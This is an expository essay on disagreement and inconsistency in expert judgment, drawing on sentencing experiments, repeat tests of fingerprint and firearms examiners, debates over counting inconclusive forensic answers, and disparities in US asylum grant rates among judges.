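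They also argue, mostly mistakenly, that real disparity is probably greater than their figures because they did not measure how much a judge's sentences vary over time. Each sentence a judge gave already reflects any wavering that day, so the 4.3 years includes it too.

The 1974 experiment is a better test of whether thin files cause the disagreement, because it used real files. In the twenty main cases, judges asked for more information in only 34 of 972 responses, yet their sentences still varied widely. Partridge and Eldridge also varied single facts in ten further cases, giving each half of the judges a different version. In two of these cases, one version included a recommendation from the probation office. The judges who saw it did not agree noticeably more than those who did not. In another case, a record of convictions led to longer sentences than a record of arrests alone, but the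 judges disagreed about as much in either version. Most of these groups had fewer than 25 judges, so the experiment could detect only large effects.

Partridge and Eldridge worried more that the sentences had no real consequences. A judge inclined to be tough can be tougher when no family will suffer, and one inclined to take a chance on probation runs no risk that the offender will find another victim. A few judges imposed sentences that the law did not allow, which suggests they took less care than usual. Partridge and Eldridge reasoned that this carelessness should matter least where judges could rely on long habit, so they looked separately at experienced judges sentencing familiar types of crime. Disagreement was about as wide in those cases as in the others. They concluded that the study probably exaggerated the disagreement only slightly, if at all, which is reasonable, though the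 test is indirect.

The experiment may have understated how much sentences vary in practice, because all the judges read the same report on each defendant, whereas in real life different probation officers might describe similar defendants differently. It may also have overstated the variation, because judges in the Eastern District of New York normally consulted two colleagues before passing sentence, and the experiment left that step out.

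In their guide to running an audit, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein make the stronger claim that if professionals disagree widely about simplified cases, disagreement about real ones could only be worse. That does not follow, because extra detail gives people more to disagree about but can also settle a question that a short description left open. A judge who reads only that a robber "used a weapon" may picture a gun or a penknife, and would learn which it was from a full file.

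The two sentencing studies give some support to the idea that richer files bring out more individual reactions. Level noise was about a third of the noise variance with the short cards, but only about a tenth of the variance in ranks with the full files. The comparison is loose, because one figure is based on years and the other on ranks, and the second study covered a much wider range of crimes. Still, it suggests that an audit with very simple cases may make assessors look more consistently harsh or lenient than they are, and understate how much they differ over the details of a case.

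The main reason to trust the insurance audit is that the company's own executives wrote the cases and none of them disputed the results. In real underwriting, though, people can also question the client or ask a colleague, which a written case doesn't allow. Those conversations could narrow the 55 percent difference considerably, or widen it if two underwriters asked different questions and got different facts.

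## Repeat tests of forensic examiners

No judge in the sentencing studies sentenced the same offender twice, and nobody knew the right sentence. Tests of forensic examiners can avoid both problems. Researchers collect the fingerprints themselves, so they know which finger left each one. (Studies of court-appointed psychological evaluators, for instance, have no such answer key.) Researchers can also send an examiner the same prints again months later.

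### The task and the first large test

A latent print is a mark that a finger leaves by accident, for example at a crime scene. It is often small, smudged or distorted. An examiner first looks at the latent print alone and judges it "no value" if it has too little detail to be worth comparing. Otherwise the examiner compares it with an exemplar, a cleaner print that police took from a known person with ink or a scanner. The examiner then chooses between identification (the same finger made both), exclusion (different fingers made them) and inconclusive. Examiners have no numerical standard for how much detail is enough and rely on their expertise.

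An examiner can make two kinds of provable error: a false identification (false positive), which links a print to someone who did not leave it, and a false exclusion (false negative), which rules out the person who did. Decisions of "inconclusive" and "no value" cannot be scored as right or wrong in the same way, because knowing whose finger made a print does not settle whether the print has enough detail for anyone to reach a conclusion.

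The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) traces the first large test of fingerprint examiners to the FBI's arrest of Brandon Mayfield in 2004. FBI examiners had wrongly matched his fingerprint to one from the Madrid train bombings, but Mayfield, an American, had no connection to the attacks. An internal committee then recommended testing examiners on prints of known origin.

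Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, tested fingerprint examiners for the FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research organisation. They gave 169 practising examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 744 pairs. In 520 of these pairs, both prints came from the same finger. For the other 224, the researchers searched an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that looked similar but came from different fingers. An average of 23 examiners judged each pair, working alone and unable to go back to earlier answers.

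The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs, a rate of 0.1 percent. They made false exclusions in 7.5 percent of comparisons of matching pairs. Sixty-five percent of the examiners said they were unaware of having made a false exclusion since their training, but 85 percent made at least one in the test.

The 0.1 percent is the share of non-matching comparisons that examiners wrongly called identifications. The National Institute of Justice explains it as one wrong answer in every 1,000 identifications, but 0.2 percent of identifications were wrong. The difference between a share of comparisons and a share of conclusions matters more for exclusions. When the latent print was good enough for an identification, about 11 percent of exclusions were wrong, partly because 59 percent of those comparisons were of matching prints. A smaller share of exclusions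 would be wrong in a laboratory where most comparisons are of non-matching prints.

### The same examiners seven months later

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 of the examiners about seven months after the first test. Each received 25 fingerprint pairs they had already judged, without being told. They repeated 89.1 percent of their identifications and 90.1 percent of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive.

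The first test shows how often a second examiner made the same kinds of decision. The figures below group decisions by how difficult the examiner found the comparison.

| First decision | Same examiner repeated it | Another examiner reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, obvious to medium | 92% | 85% |
| Identification, difficult or very difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion, obvious to medium | 88% | 77% |
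| Exclusion, difficult or very difficult | 70% | 50% |

Examiners agreed with themselves more than with each other, but for difficult prints they did neither reliably.

Occasion noise can now be separated from the rest. Score an exclusion as 1 and any other answer as 0. Two answers that differ have a squared difference of 1, so half the rate of disagreement is a variance, as with the duplicate assessments described earlier. On non-matching pairs, examiners contradicted their own earlier answer 14.1 percent of the time, which Ulery and colleagues put at about 70 percent of the rate at which they contradicted one another. That implies a rate of about 20 percent between examiners, and hence:

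- occasion noise² = 0.141 / 2, or about 0.07
- system noise² = 0.20 / 2, or about 0.10

Roughly 70 percent of the noise variance is occasion noise, and the remaining 30 percent is level and pattern noise. The result is similar for decisions about whether a latent print was good enough for an identification. On the 197 retested prints that had divided the examiners, they contradicted their own earlier decisions 16.7 percent of the time and disagreed with each other 24.8 percent of the time, a ratio of about two-thirds.

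Changes in examiners' standards over the seven months probably explain only a small part of the inconsistency. During the first test, examiners sometimes saw the same latent print twice within days, and they changed their minds about whether it was good enough for an identification 7.8 percent of the time, compared with 10.3 percent after seven months. The small gap also suggests that few examiners were repeating answers from memory. In real work, however, an examiner can return to a hard comparison before reporting it, so the test may overstate how inconsistent reported decisions are.

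### Hard prints and personal thresholds

The changed decisions were concentrated on pairs that examiners had originally disagreed about. In the random sample of 389 matching pairs that examiners saw again, there were 257 on which everyone had originally agreed about whether to make an identification. Someone later changed that decision on only 2 of these, compared with 44 of the other 132.

Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020), in *Why do latent fingerprint examiners differ in their conclusions?*, tried to predict individual answers on the prints that divided examiners. They could predict about 80 percent of answers correctly using only how most other examiners had answered. Adding the examiner's general readiness to reach a conclusion raised the figure from 81 to 86 percent for judging whether a latent print was good enough for an identification, from 80 to 82 percent for identifications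 and from 80 to 85 percent for exclusions. The print therefore matters most, but examiners also have personal thresholds for how much detail is enough, and differences in these thresholds are level noise.

Most of the remaining unpredictability came from examiners' inconsistency with themselves. Suppose the print and the examiner's usual caution imply a 90 percent chance that he will call a latent print good enough. If each answer is in effect an independent draw with those odds, his two answers will differ 18 percent of the time (1 − (0.9² + 0.1²)). If instead nine in ten such examiners would always say yes and the tenth always no, nobody would ever change his answer. Hicklin and colleagues found that examiners changed their answers about as often as the first calculation predicts. There can therefore be little pattern noise in these decisions, unlike in those of the sentencing judges, who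 disagreed persistently about robbery and fraud. There were too few repeated decisions to be as confident about identifications and exclusions.

Luby, Mazumder and Junker (2019), in *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior*, reached a similar view of the 2011 data with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives every person and every test item a number on the same scale. In the simplest version,

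chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(proficiency − difficulty))

so an examiner whose proficiency equals a pair's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of being right. This allows a fair comparison between examiners who happened to receive easy pairs and those who received hard ones.

Luby and colleagues then applied the same formula to each step of an examiner's decision, replacing proficiency with a tendency to choose one option over the other. At the "no value" step, estimates ran from about −6 to 6 for examiners and from about −10 to 20 for prints. Part of the difference arises because there were far more pairs than examiners, and a larger group usually has more extreme members. Examiners differed more in how readily they judged a print to have no value, and in how readily they committed to a conclusion, than in whether they thought a pair looked more like a match or a non-match. Most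 gave 20 to 40 inconclusive answers, but some gave as few as 5 and others as many as 60.

Temperament may be related to these thresholds. Aggadi, Coon and Busey (2025), in *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, gave 56 examiners 14 borderline pairs of prints, plus two latent prints that appeared on screen piece by piece. Examiners under more stress made more identifications, as did those with a stronger "need for closure", a dislike of leaving questions open. All 14 pairs matched, so the extra identifications on them were correct. The correlation cannot show that stress caused them.

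### Few false identifications, much disagreement

One of the six false identifications in 2011 concerned a pair that 26 examiners compared. Eight correctly excluded it, 17 called it inconclusive and one made the false identification. Of the 325 possible pairs of examiners, 161, or 50 percent, disagreed. In 136 of those, one examiner excluded and the other called the comparison inconclusive. Without the examiner who made the false identification, 45 percent of the remaining pairs of examiners would still disagree.

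The same thing can happen across a whole caseload. If a cautious examiner excludes 40 of 100 non-matching pairs, a bolder one excludes 90, and both call the rest inconclusive, neither declares a false match, but they disagree on at least 50 pairs. In the 2011 test, examiners differed enough for this to matter. The share of non-matching pairs on which an examiner reached any conclusion ranged from 7 to 96 percent. Each examiner saw only about 33 such pairs, and the sets differed, so some of that range is due to chance.

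### What has changed since, and who makes the errors

The FBI has since replaced its fingerprint database with a larger one, which returns closer lookalikes and so might cause more false identifications. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions* (2025) reports a newer test of 156 examiners on pairs of prints from searches of the new database. The call for participants, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), dates from February 2023. Each examiner received 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs.

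| Share of all responses, including "no value" | First test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| False identifications (non-matching pairs) | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| False exclusions (matching pairs) | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Correct identifications (matching pairs) | 32% | 63% |
| Any conclusion (non-matching pairs) | 71% | 70% |

The 5.3 percent is the 2011 study's 7.5 percent recalculated to include prints that examiners set aside as unusable, because the newer figure includes them too. Performance on non-matching pairs barely changed, and the paper reports no evidence that false identifications have become more common. The rate of correct identifications doubled. Examiners may have improved, but Ulery and colleagues deliberately included many poor prints among their matching pairs, which could explain much of the difference.

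One participant made most of the false identifications in the newer test. To and Cuellar (2026) report 11,394 responses on non-matching pairs in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, so the 0.2 percent rate represents only about 23 errors. In an earlier eye-tracking study of 121 examiners by Hicklin and colleagues, one person also made six of the ten false identifications. The recordings showed that this examiner had compared the prints in detail and taken longer than the others, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

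False exclusions are much less concentrated. *Factors associated with latent fingerprint exclusion determinations* (2017) reports that they were spread widely across examiners and images, though some examiners and some images were more prone to them. In the 2011 test, the three examiners with the highest rates made only 5 percent of the false exclusions.

An average false identification rate is therefore weak evidence of any one examiner's accuracy. An examiner who wrongly identified 2 percent of non-matching pairs, about twenty times the average rate, would have about an even chance of judging 33 such pairs without a false identification (0.98³³ is 0.51), so a test of that length cannot reliably distinguish that examiner from one who never makes this error.

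### Whether a second examiner would catch the errors

In the 2011 test, no two examiners made the same false identification. The examiners who had made four of the six errors were later retested on the same prints, and none repeated the error. Ulery and colleagues concluded that blind verification, in which a second examiner judges the prints without knowing the first one's answer, would have detected all six. Hicklin and colleagues later withdrew the general form of this claim because, across their first three large tests, they found four pairs of prints on which more than one examiner made the same false identification. For the eye-tracking study they had deliberately chosen pairs that had misled people before or seemed likely to, so such cases should be rarer in ordinary work. The newer test had none.

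A second examiner would catch more false exclusions than a second look by the first. On the retest, examiners repeated 30 percent of their false exclusions, whereas the researchers estimated that a different examiner would have made the same error in 19 percent of cases. If a second examiner checked every exclusion blind, the rate of false exclusions endorsed by both would be about 1.7 percent, compared with 8.8 percent for these examiners working alone. A second person does better partly because examiners with high error rates make a disproportionate share of the errors, so a colleague picked at random is likely to be more accurate.

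Multiplying error rates would underestimate how often two examiners make the same mistake. In 2011 an examiner had a 5.3 percent chance of wrongly excluding a matching pair, counting the prints of no value. If all pairs were equally misleading, two examiners would both wrongly exclude a matching pair in 0.053², or 0.28 percent, of cases. The researchers estimated 0.85 percent, three times as many, because some prints mislead almost everyone. Fifteen of the 18 examiners who received one pair with a badly distorted exemplar excluded it, and nobody made the correct identification. An auditor without the answer key would find very little noise in their judgments of that pair because most of them agreed.

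Many laboratories would not get the full benefit of a second examination. The second examiner usually knows the first one's conclusion, and American laboratories must verify identifications but often don't check exclusions. If the two examiners disagree, someone must still work out which one made the mistake.

### Bullets and cartridge cases

Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether one gun fired them. Their scale runs from identification to elimination, with three grades of inconclusive between them and a separate answer for unsuitable items. In a study for the FBI, the Ames Laboratory in Iowa posted sets of bullets and cartridge cases to volunteers, then sent some sets again to the same or different people. *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (Dorfman and Valliant, 2022) gives these rates of disagreement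 for bullets:

| Bullets | Same examiner, twice | Different examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Same gun, all grades | 21.0% | 32.2% |
| Same gun, inconclusives merged | 16.6% | 27.6% |
| Different guns, all grades | 35.3% | 69.1% |
| Different guns, inconclusives merged | 16.4% | 45.4% |

These examiners also made few false identifications. *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021) reports a rate of 0.66 percent for bullets. Again, a minority made many of the mistakes, with 13 examiners responsible for 54 of the 112 false identifications and false eliminations. But when two examiners compared the same set of bullets from different guns, they disagreed almost half the time, even after the researchers merged the inconclusive grades into one.

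Occasion noise makes up a smaller share of the noise variance here than it does for fingerprints. With the inconclusives merged, it accounts for about 60 percent for bullets from the same gun (16.6 / 27.6) and 36 percent for bullets from different guns. Laboratory rules may be one reason, since some laboratories allow an elimination only if the bullets differ in features common to a whole model of gun, such as the number of grooves in the barrel. The different guns in this study were always of the same brand and model, so an examiner following such a rule would usually have had to answer "inconclusive", even if the finer marks looked very different.

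The original report called the consistency satisfactory because examiners agreed more often than they would by chance. Dorfman and Valliant object that chance is far too low a standard for evidence that can send someone to prison. In comparisons involving different guns, examiners repeated their exact answer 64.7 percent of the time, compared with about 28 percent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.51. That is clearly better than guessing, but they still changed their answer in more than a third of cases.

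The volunteers may not have been typical. Of the 250 who received packets, 173 returned the first one and only 105 stayed long enough to be included in the consistency figures. *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022) warns that missing answers can also distort error rates, because examiners make more mistakes on items they find difficult and may leave those blank.

### Are inconclusive answers errors?

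Forensic scientists have disagreed since about 2019 over how to count inconclusive answers, and the choice can greatly change an error rate. In the newer fingerprint test, false identifications made up 0.2 percent of comparisons of non-matching pairs. The rate rises to 0.3 percent if inconclusive answers are left out and to 16 percent if they are counted as errors.

Critics argue that the usual method of measuring error rates makes examiners look more accurate than they are. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, discusses a test in which handwriting examiners made 114 false identifications in 3,713 decisions, a reported rate of 3.1 percent. He argues that including inconclusive answers in the denominator in effect counts them as correct, and that the rate without them is 3.6 percent. *How to make better forensic decisions* argues more broadly that examiners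 may answer "inconclusive" in every case they would be likely to get wrong, so their accuracy on the remaining cases is a poor measure of their ability on hard ones.

In *Reply to Kukucka*, the handwriting researchers Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answered that inconclusives do not count as errors in their false positive rate, but do not count as correct in their true negative rate either. In *Are Inconclusive Decisions in Forensic Science as Deficient as They Are Said*, Biedermann, Bozza and colleagues (2019) use decision theory to defend inconclusive answers. For example, an examiner who considers a false identification 100 times as bad as an inconclusive answer should make an identification only when he is more than 99 percent sure. A colleague who considers it 20 times as bad needs to be only 95 percent sure. If both are 97 percent sure about the same pair, the first should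 answer "inconclusive" and the second should identify, although they read the evidence identically and differ only in how bad they consider a false identification.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, argue that two error rates cannot describe a method with three possible answers. An examiner who called every comparison inconclusive would make no false identifications or false exclusions, just like one who was always right. They recommend publishing how often each answer occurs for matching and for non-matching pairs. In the newer fingerprint test, 17.5 percent of responses on matching pairs and 12.9 percent on non-matching pairs were inconclusive. An inconclusive answer was only about 1.4 times as likely when the prints matched, so it is weak evidence in either direction. An identification was about 300 times as likely when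 they matched.

This is better than relabelling inconclusive answers as errors, because it makes excessive caution visible, as critics rightly want, without counting a declined answer as a wrong one. The researchers Dror and Scurich instead propose letting a panel of experts or the majority of participants decide when an inconclusive answer is a mistake. But the majority can be wrong, as it was for the pair with the distorted exemplar, where 15 of 18 examiners excluded the correct finger. Under a majority rule, that evidence would count as sufficient, and the three examiners who reached no conclusion would be marked wrong.

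## Court records: asylum decisions under near-random assignment

The underwriters, judges and forensic examiners in the studies above knew that researchers would examine their answers, and few of those answers affected anyone. In American asylum cases, by contrast, applicants must show a well-founded fear of persecution in their own country on grounds such as religion or political opinion, and most of those refused face deportation. The government records each outcome and the official who decided it, so researchers can compare officials without running an experiment.

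People who come forward on their own to seek asylum start with an interview at a regional office of the Department of Homeland Security. If the asylum officer there does not grant asylum, the claim usually goes to an immigration judge, who is an employee of the Department of Justice. The judge hears the claim from the beginning, and a government lawyer argues the other side. Judges also hear claims from people who ask for asylum only after their arrest.

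### How a lottery replaces identical files

When a court assigns asylum claims by lot, large gaps between its judges' grant rates must come from the judges. *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a 2016 report by the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), compares this arrangement to a drug trial in which the applicants are the patients and the judges are the treatments. TRAC is a nonprofit research project that obtains court records through freedom of information requests.

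Chance still produces some gaps between judges' grant rates. If a judge has an even chance of granting each claim, the grant rate over 100 claims has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100). TRAC publishes rates only for judges with at least 100 decisions. Twelve identical judges with 100 decisions each would typically show a gap of about 16 points between the highest rate and the lowest. A gap of that size in a court of twelve is therefore weak evidence that the judges differ, but chance cannot explain a gap of 80 points.

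Samaha (2009) points out in *Randomization in Adjudication* that courts make some of their outcomes random when they assign judges by lot, even though a judge who decided a case by flipping a coin would commit serious misconduct.

Some cases are not assigned at random. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) describes an automated system that assigns cases in the immigration courts, which administrators can override to even out workloads. Reopened cases generally go back to the judge who first had them. Some courts send all claims by unaccompanied children to one judge, though such special categories make up only a few percent of cases.

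### One office, one nationality

*Refugee Roulette* covers 133,000 decisions by 884 asylum officers over seven years and 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. The comparison of asylum offices uses only the 527 officers who had each decided at least fifty claims from selected countries. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues chose countries with many applicants and a national grant rate of at least 30 percent, so that no official in the comparison handled mainly hopeless claims.

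They then compared officials in the same office or court who had decided claims from the same country. They identified the asylum offices only by letter because the government withheld the offices' names.

| Office or court | Applicants | Lowest grant rate | Average | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami court | Colombian | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York court | Albanian | 5% | 67% | 96% |
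| San Francisco court | Indian | 3% | 52% | 84% |
| Los Angeles court | Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| Asylum office H | Chinese | 0% | 15% | 68% |
| Asylum office C | Indian | 3% | 39% | 88% |

The two Los Angeles judges at the extremes had decided 117 and 118 Chinese claims, enough to keep the standard error of each judge's grant rate below 5 percentage points. One officer in office H decided 273 Chinese claims and granted none. An officer who granted claims at that office's average rate would have had practically no chance of doing the same.

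The disagreement involves more than one or two outlying judges in each court. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues counted officials whose grant rate was more than 50 percent above or below the local average, which for Colombians in Miami means above 45 percent or below 15 percent. Half of the Miami judges and ten of the 22 Los Angeles judges with Chinese applicants differed from their local average by that much.

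This standard sets narrower limits for offices that grant fewer claims. Office D granted 62 percent of claims from the selected countries, so its limits were 31 and 93 percent, and only one of its 64 officers fell outside them. Office H granted 26 percent, so its limits were 13 and 39 percent, and 27 of its 53 officers fell outside them. The standard partly explains that contrast, but offices A and G had nearly equal averages, 35 and 38 percent, and the share of outliers was 6 percent in one and 35 percent in the other. All the offices had the same procedure, in which a supervisor reviewed every decision before the applicant received it.

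Office C shows pattern noise, which is rarely visible in court-type records. The office looked like one of the more consistent ones by overall grant rates, with only about one officer in eleven an outlier across all the selected countries together. Officers also had similar grant rates for Chinese applicants, but 15 of 39 were outliers for Indian applicants. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suspect that the officers disagreed about how much persecution there was in India, or how much fraud there was among Indian applicants.

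Judges' backgrounds predicted some of the level noise. Female immigration judges granted 53.8 percent of claims and male judges 37.3 percent, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for other characteristics of the judges and applicants. Among asylum officers, men granted claims slightly more often than women, at 44 percent compared with 41 percent, so gender alone is a poor explanation.

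### Grant rates and the bench since 2024

The gaps between judges persisted for two decades. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that in the six years to August 2025, one San Francisco judge granted 97.1 percent of claims and another granted 4.8 percent. In New York City, the highest and lowest grant rates were 92.4 and 2.6 percent. The gap was 84 or 85 percentage points in Boston, Sacramento and Arlington, Virginia.

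The gap between the extremes is a crude measure because it tends to grow with the number of judges. If judges' tendencies follow a bell curve, a court with 50 judges will typically have nearly twice the gap of a court with five, even when its judges are no more varied. San Francisco and New York were also the courts with the most judges in TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024). Court size doesn't explain all the variation, since El Paso and Tucson had five judges each but gaps of 66 and 16 points. A court's gap can also change quickly. TRAC's *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* named Sacramento as a place where the choice of judge mattered relatively little in 2016 to 2021, but the gap there was 86 points in 2019 to 2024.

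Judges have granted far fewer asylum claims since 2024. The national grant rate fell from 38.2 percent in August 2024 to 19.2 percent a year later. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports a rate of 5.5 percent for June 2026. The rate was above 50 percent before it began to fall under President Biden, and the decline generally accelerated under President Trump.

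The judges have changed too. TRAC counts 279 who resigned or were fired in fiscal 2025 and 2026, equal to 38 percent of the 735 serving at the end of fiscal 2024. About 5 percent left each year under Biden. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum claims in fiscal 2026, only 43 percent had served before Trump returned to office. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that he removed judges with high grant rates, which would by itself narrow the gaps among those who remain.

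Of the 130 judges who decided claims throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, with a median increase of 28 percentage points. A shift that most judges share changes the average judgment, so it is not noise.

The shift makes TRAC's recent six-year figures harder to interpret, because random assignment makes caseloads comparable only within one court and one period. Two judges who would have granted exactly the same claims in any given month would have pooled grant rates about 40 percentage points apart if one heard most of her claims in a year when judges granted half of them and the other in a year when they granted a tenth.

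### Do the judges really face the same cases?

Judges in different courts do not draw cases from the same pool. In the years that Ramji-Nogales and colleagues studied, the Atlanta court granted 7 percent of Chinese asylum claims, while the Orlando court granted 76 percent. The researchers doubted that stronger applicants went to Orlando, but random assignment within each court does not rule that out. TRAC therefore advises comparing judges only with colleagues on the same court.

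Even under near-random assignment, caseloads can differ. Some judges have specialized dockets, and TRAC warns that their grant rates may differ from their colleagues' for legitimate reasons. In Canada, *Troubling patterns in Canadian refugee adjudication* (Rehaag, 2008) found that some adjudicators accepted virtually every claim in 2006 while others rarely accepted any. But the Canadian board let adjudicators specialize in particular regions of the world, and Rehaag acknowledges that this affected their rates.

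Nationality is the easiest difference between applicants to control for. The comparisons in the table above hold it constant, which also removes most differences in language. Applicants from one country can still have very different histories, but near-random assignment within an office should spread those histories evenly across decision-makers.

In the American data, judges granted 45.6 percent of claims from applicants with a representative and 16.3 percent from those without. Even in the implausible case that one judge saw only applicants with lawyers and a colleague saw only applicants without them, these averages would put their grant rates 29 points apart, far less than the 83 points between the extreme Miami judges with Colombian applicants. The 29 points probably overstate the effect of lawyers, who may turn away weak claims.

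Detention could produce larger differences between judges, because detained people often have weaker ties and less help, and some judges hear almost only detained cases. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues excluded detained applicants as far as the records allowed. TRAC's tables include them, often under separate detention courts, so each judge's report gives some details of the caseload.

Fischman ran the narrowest test in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*. He took 2,593 claims by Chinese applicants that reached the New York court in 2003, and excluded people who had asked for asylum only during deportation proceedings. He had first checked whether nationalities were spread evenly among the judges. An imbalance as large as the one he found would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, and he thought it might have arisen because judges were busy at different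 times of year. Even with nationality, court and year fixed and most detained applicants excluded, the judges' grant rates ranged from 2 to 89 percent and were spread fairly evenly across that range.

Fischman also noticed that applicants more often withdraw or abandon a claim when they draw a strict judge. Many studies of these records count only grants and denials, so they leave those claims out. If the applicants would have lost, this makes strict judges look less strict than they are. Fischman counted withdrawn and abandoned claims as unsuccessful.

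Another approach is to adjust statistically for nationality, lawyers and other recorded facts. The US Government Accountability Office did this in 2016, but TRAC notes that the office had no measure of each claim's strength, so it could not rule out that some judges had received stronger claims than others. Random assignment also addresses differences in merit that were not recorded. Differences in caseload cannot credibly explain gaps of 80 points between judges hearing claims from a single nationality, but they could explain most of a 20-point gap in TRAC's pooled tables.

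### What a grant rate hides

If one judge would grant 80 of 100 claims and another would grant 20 of the same claims, they must disagree on at least 60. They disagree on exactly 60 if the lenient judge would grant every claim that the strict judge would. They could disagree on all 100, if the strict judge would grant only the 20 claims that the lenient judge would deny.

Equal grant rates, as noted earlier, can hide complete disagreement. Fischman gives the general rule for grant rates p and q:

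- least possible disagreement = the difference between p and q
- greatest possible disagreement = p + q, or 2 − p − q if that is smaller

| Pair of judges | Grant rates | Least disagreement | Greatest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 20% and 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Invented example | 50% and 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Miami extremes, Colombian claims | 5% and 88% | 83% | 93% |
| Tacoma extremes, fiscal 2010 to 2016 | 26.8% and 28.7% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

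The Miami judges would disagree on the great majority of claims whatever their reasons. In Tacoma, the three judges' grant rates were within 2 points of each other. It was one of 12 courts, out of 48 in TRAC's 2016 report, with a gap below 10 points. Tacoma therefore had very little level noise, but two judges who each grant about 28 percent of claims could still disagree on more than half of them if they never granted the same ones.

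Supreme Court justices vote on the same cases, so their actual rate of disagreement can be compared with the limits implied by their individual voting rates. Between 2000 and 2009, Justice Thomas voted in the liberal direction 29 percent of the time and Justice Ginsburg 62 percent. Those rates imply that they disagreed on between 33 and 91 percent of cases. They actually disagreed on 41 percent, with Ginsburg taking the liberal side in 37 percent and Thomas in the other 4 percent. The lower limit was quite close to the actual rate for this pair, but justices deliberate together, and one pair is weak evidence about immigration judges.

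Fischman averaged over all possible pairs of New York judges in 2003 and found that two randomly chosen judges would disagree on at least 28.8 percent of the Chinese claims and at most 51.7 percent. The rate would be as low as 28.8 percent only if all the judges ranked the claims in the same order and differed only in how strong a claim had to be for them to grant it. It would be higher if they disagreed about which claims were stronger or if individual judges were inconsistent. The sentencing judges described earlier often ranked cases differently and were often inconsistent themselves, so the true rate for asylum judges is probably well above the minimum.

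Canadian refugee appeals make it possible to estimate how much judges disagree even when they approve the same share of cases. One Federal Court judge decides from the written documents whether an appeal is arguable, and if it is, another judge holds a full hearing. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, used the second decision to check the first. If two first-stage judges let through the same share of randomly assigned appeals, but one judge's picks succeed more often at the hearing, that judge must be better at picking out appeals that colleagues also find strong.

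Norris used a statistical model built on this idea to estimate that two judges with equal approval rates would disagree on 13.2 percent of appeals. That rate is high given how few appeals are approved. A judge would reject 57.6 percent of the appeals that a colleague with the same approval rate approved. Those two figures imply that each judge approves about 11 or 12 appeals in 100, and that both approve only about five of the same ones. Kappa, the measure of agreement beyond luck, would be about 0.35. Norris found suggestive evidence that judges disagreed more because they individually misread cases than because they differed in ideology or legal interpretation.

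Another version of *Judicial Errors* relies less on modelling assumptions and gives a minimum in place of an estimate. Judges would disagree on at least 17 percent of appeals, which is 150 percent more than existing methods could establish. Those methods would have put the minimum at about 7 percent. (The two versions measure slightly different things, since the 17 percent is not restricted to judges with equal approval rates.)

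Judges also have less room to disagree when few claims succeed. In a large court with grant rate p, two randomly chosen judges can disagree on at most 2p(1 − p) of claims on average. They reach that maximum when every claim would win before the same share of judges, whatever its merits. The maximum is 47 percent at the grant rate of August 2024 and about 10 percent at the rate of June 2026. Immigration judges could therefore now agree on nine claims in ten even if almost any other judge would have rejected the few claims that succeed.

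### Meals, heat and the previous case

A judge decides each claim only once, so researchers cannot use court records to measure occasion noise the way they did by retesting fingerprint examiners. Instead, they check whether outcomes vary with circumstances that should not affect a decision, such as the hour or the weather. Each check finds at most the effect of one circumstance, and a judge's decisions could also vary a great deal for reasons that nobody recorded.

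The best-known example comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported in 2011 that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 percent after a meal break. The hearings were not in random order, which weakens the popular conclusion that hungry or tired judges deny parole. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found that prisoners without lawyers, who won less often, tended to be heard last before a break. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for lawyers.

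Andreas Glöckner later identified a second problem. Favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before lunch will end the session with mostly short cases, and therefore mostly denials. His simulations showed that this alone could produce much of the drop. The study is weak evidence that meals change decisions, and its figures are not a reliable estimate of occasion noise.

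Researchers have debated the effect of heat in more detail. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, analysed 207,000 decisions by US immigration judges and reported that a 10°F increase in the day's outdoor temperature reduced favourable decisions by 6.55 percent, even though the judges worked in air-conditioned buildings. At a grant rate of 40 percent, that is a fall of about 2.6 percentage points.

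Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, traced the result to data errors and the choice of sample. Correcting the errors cut the estimated effect of temperature by two-thirds and left it indistinguishable from zero. When he extended the period from 2000–2004 to 1990–2019, the estimate changed sign, and the larger sample ruled out an effect as big as the original one. He also found no sign of a temperature effect in federal criminal sentences.

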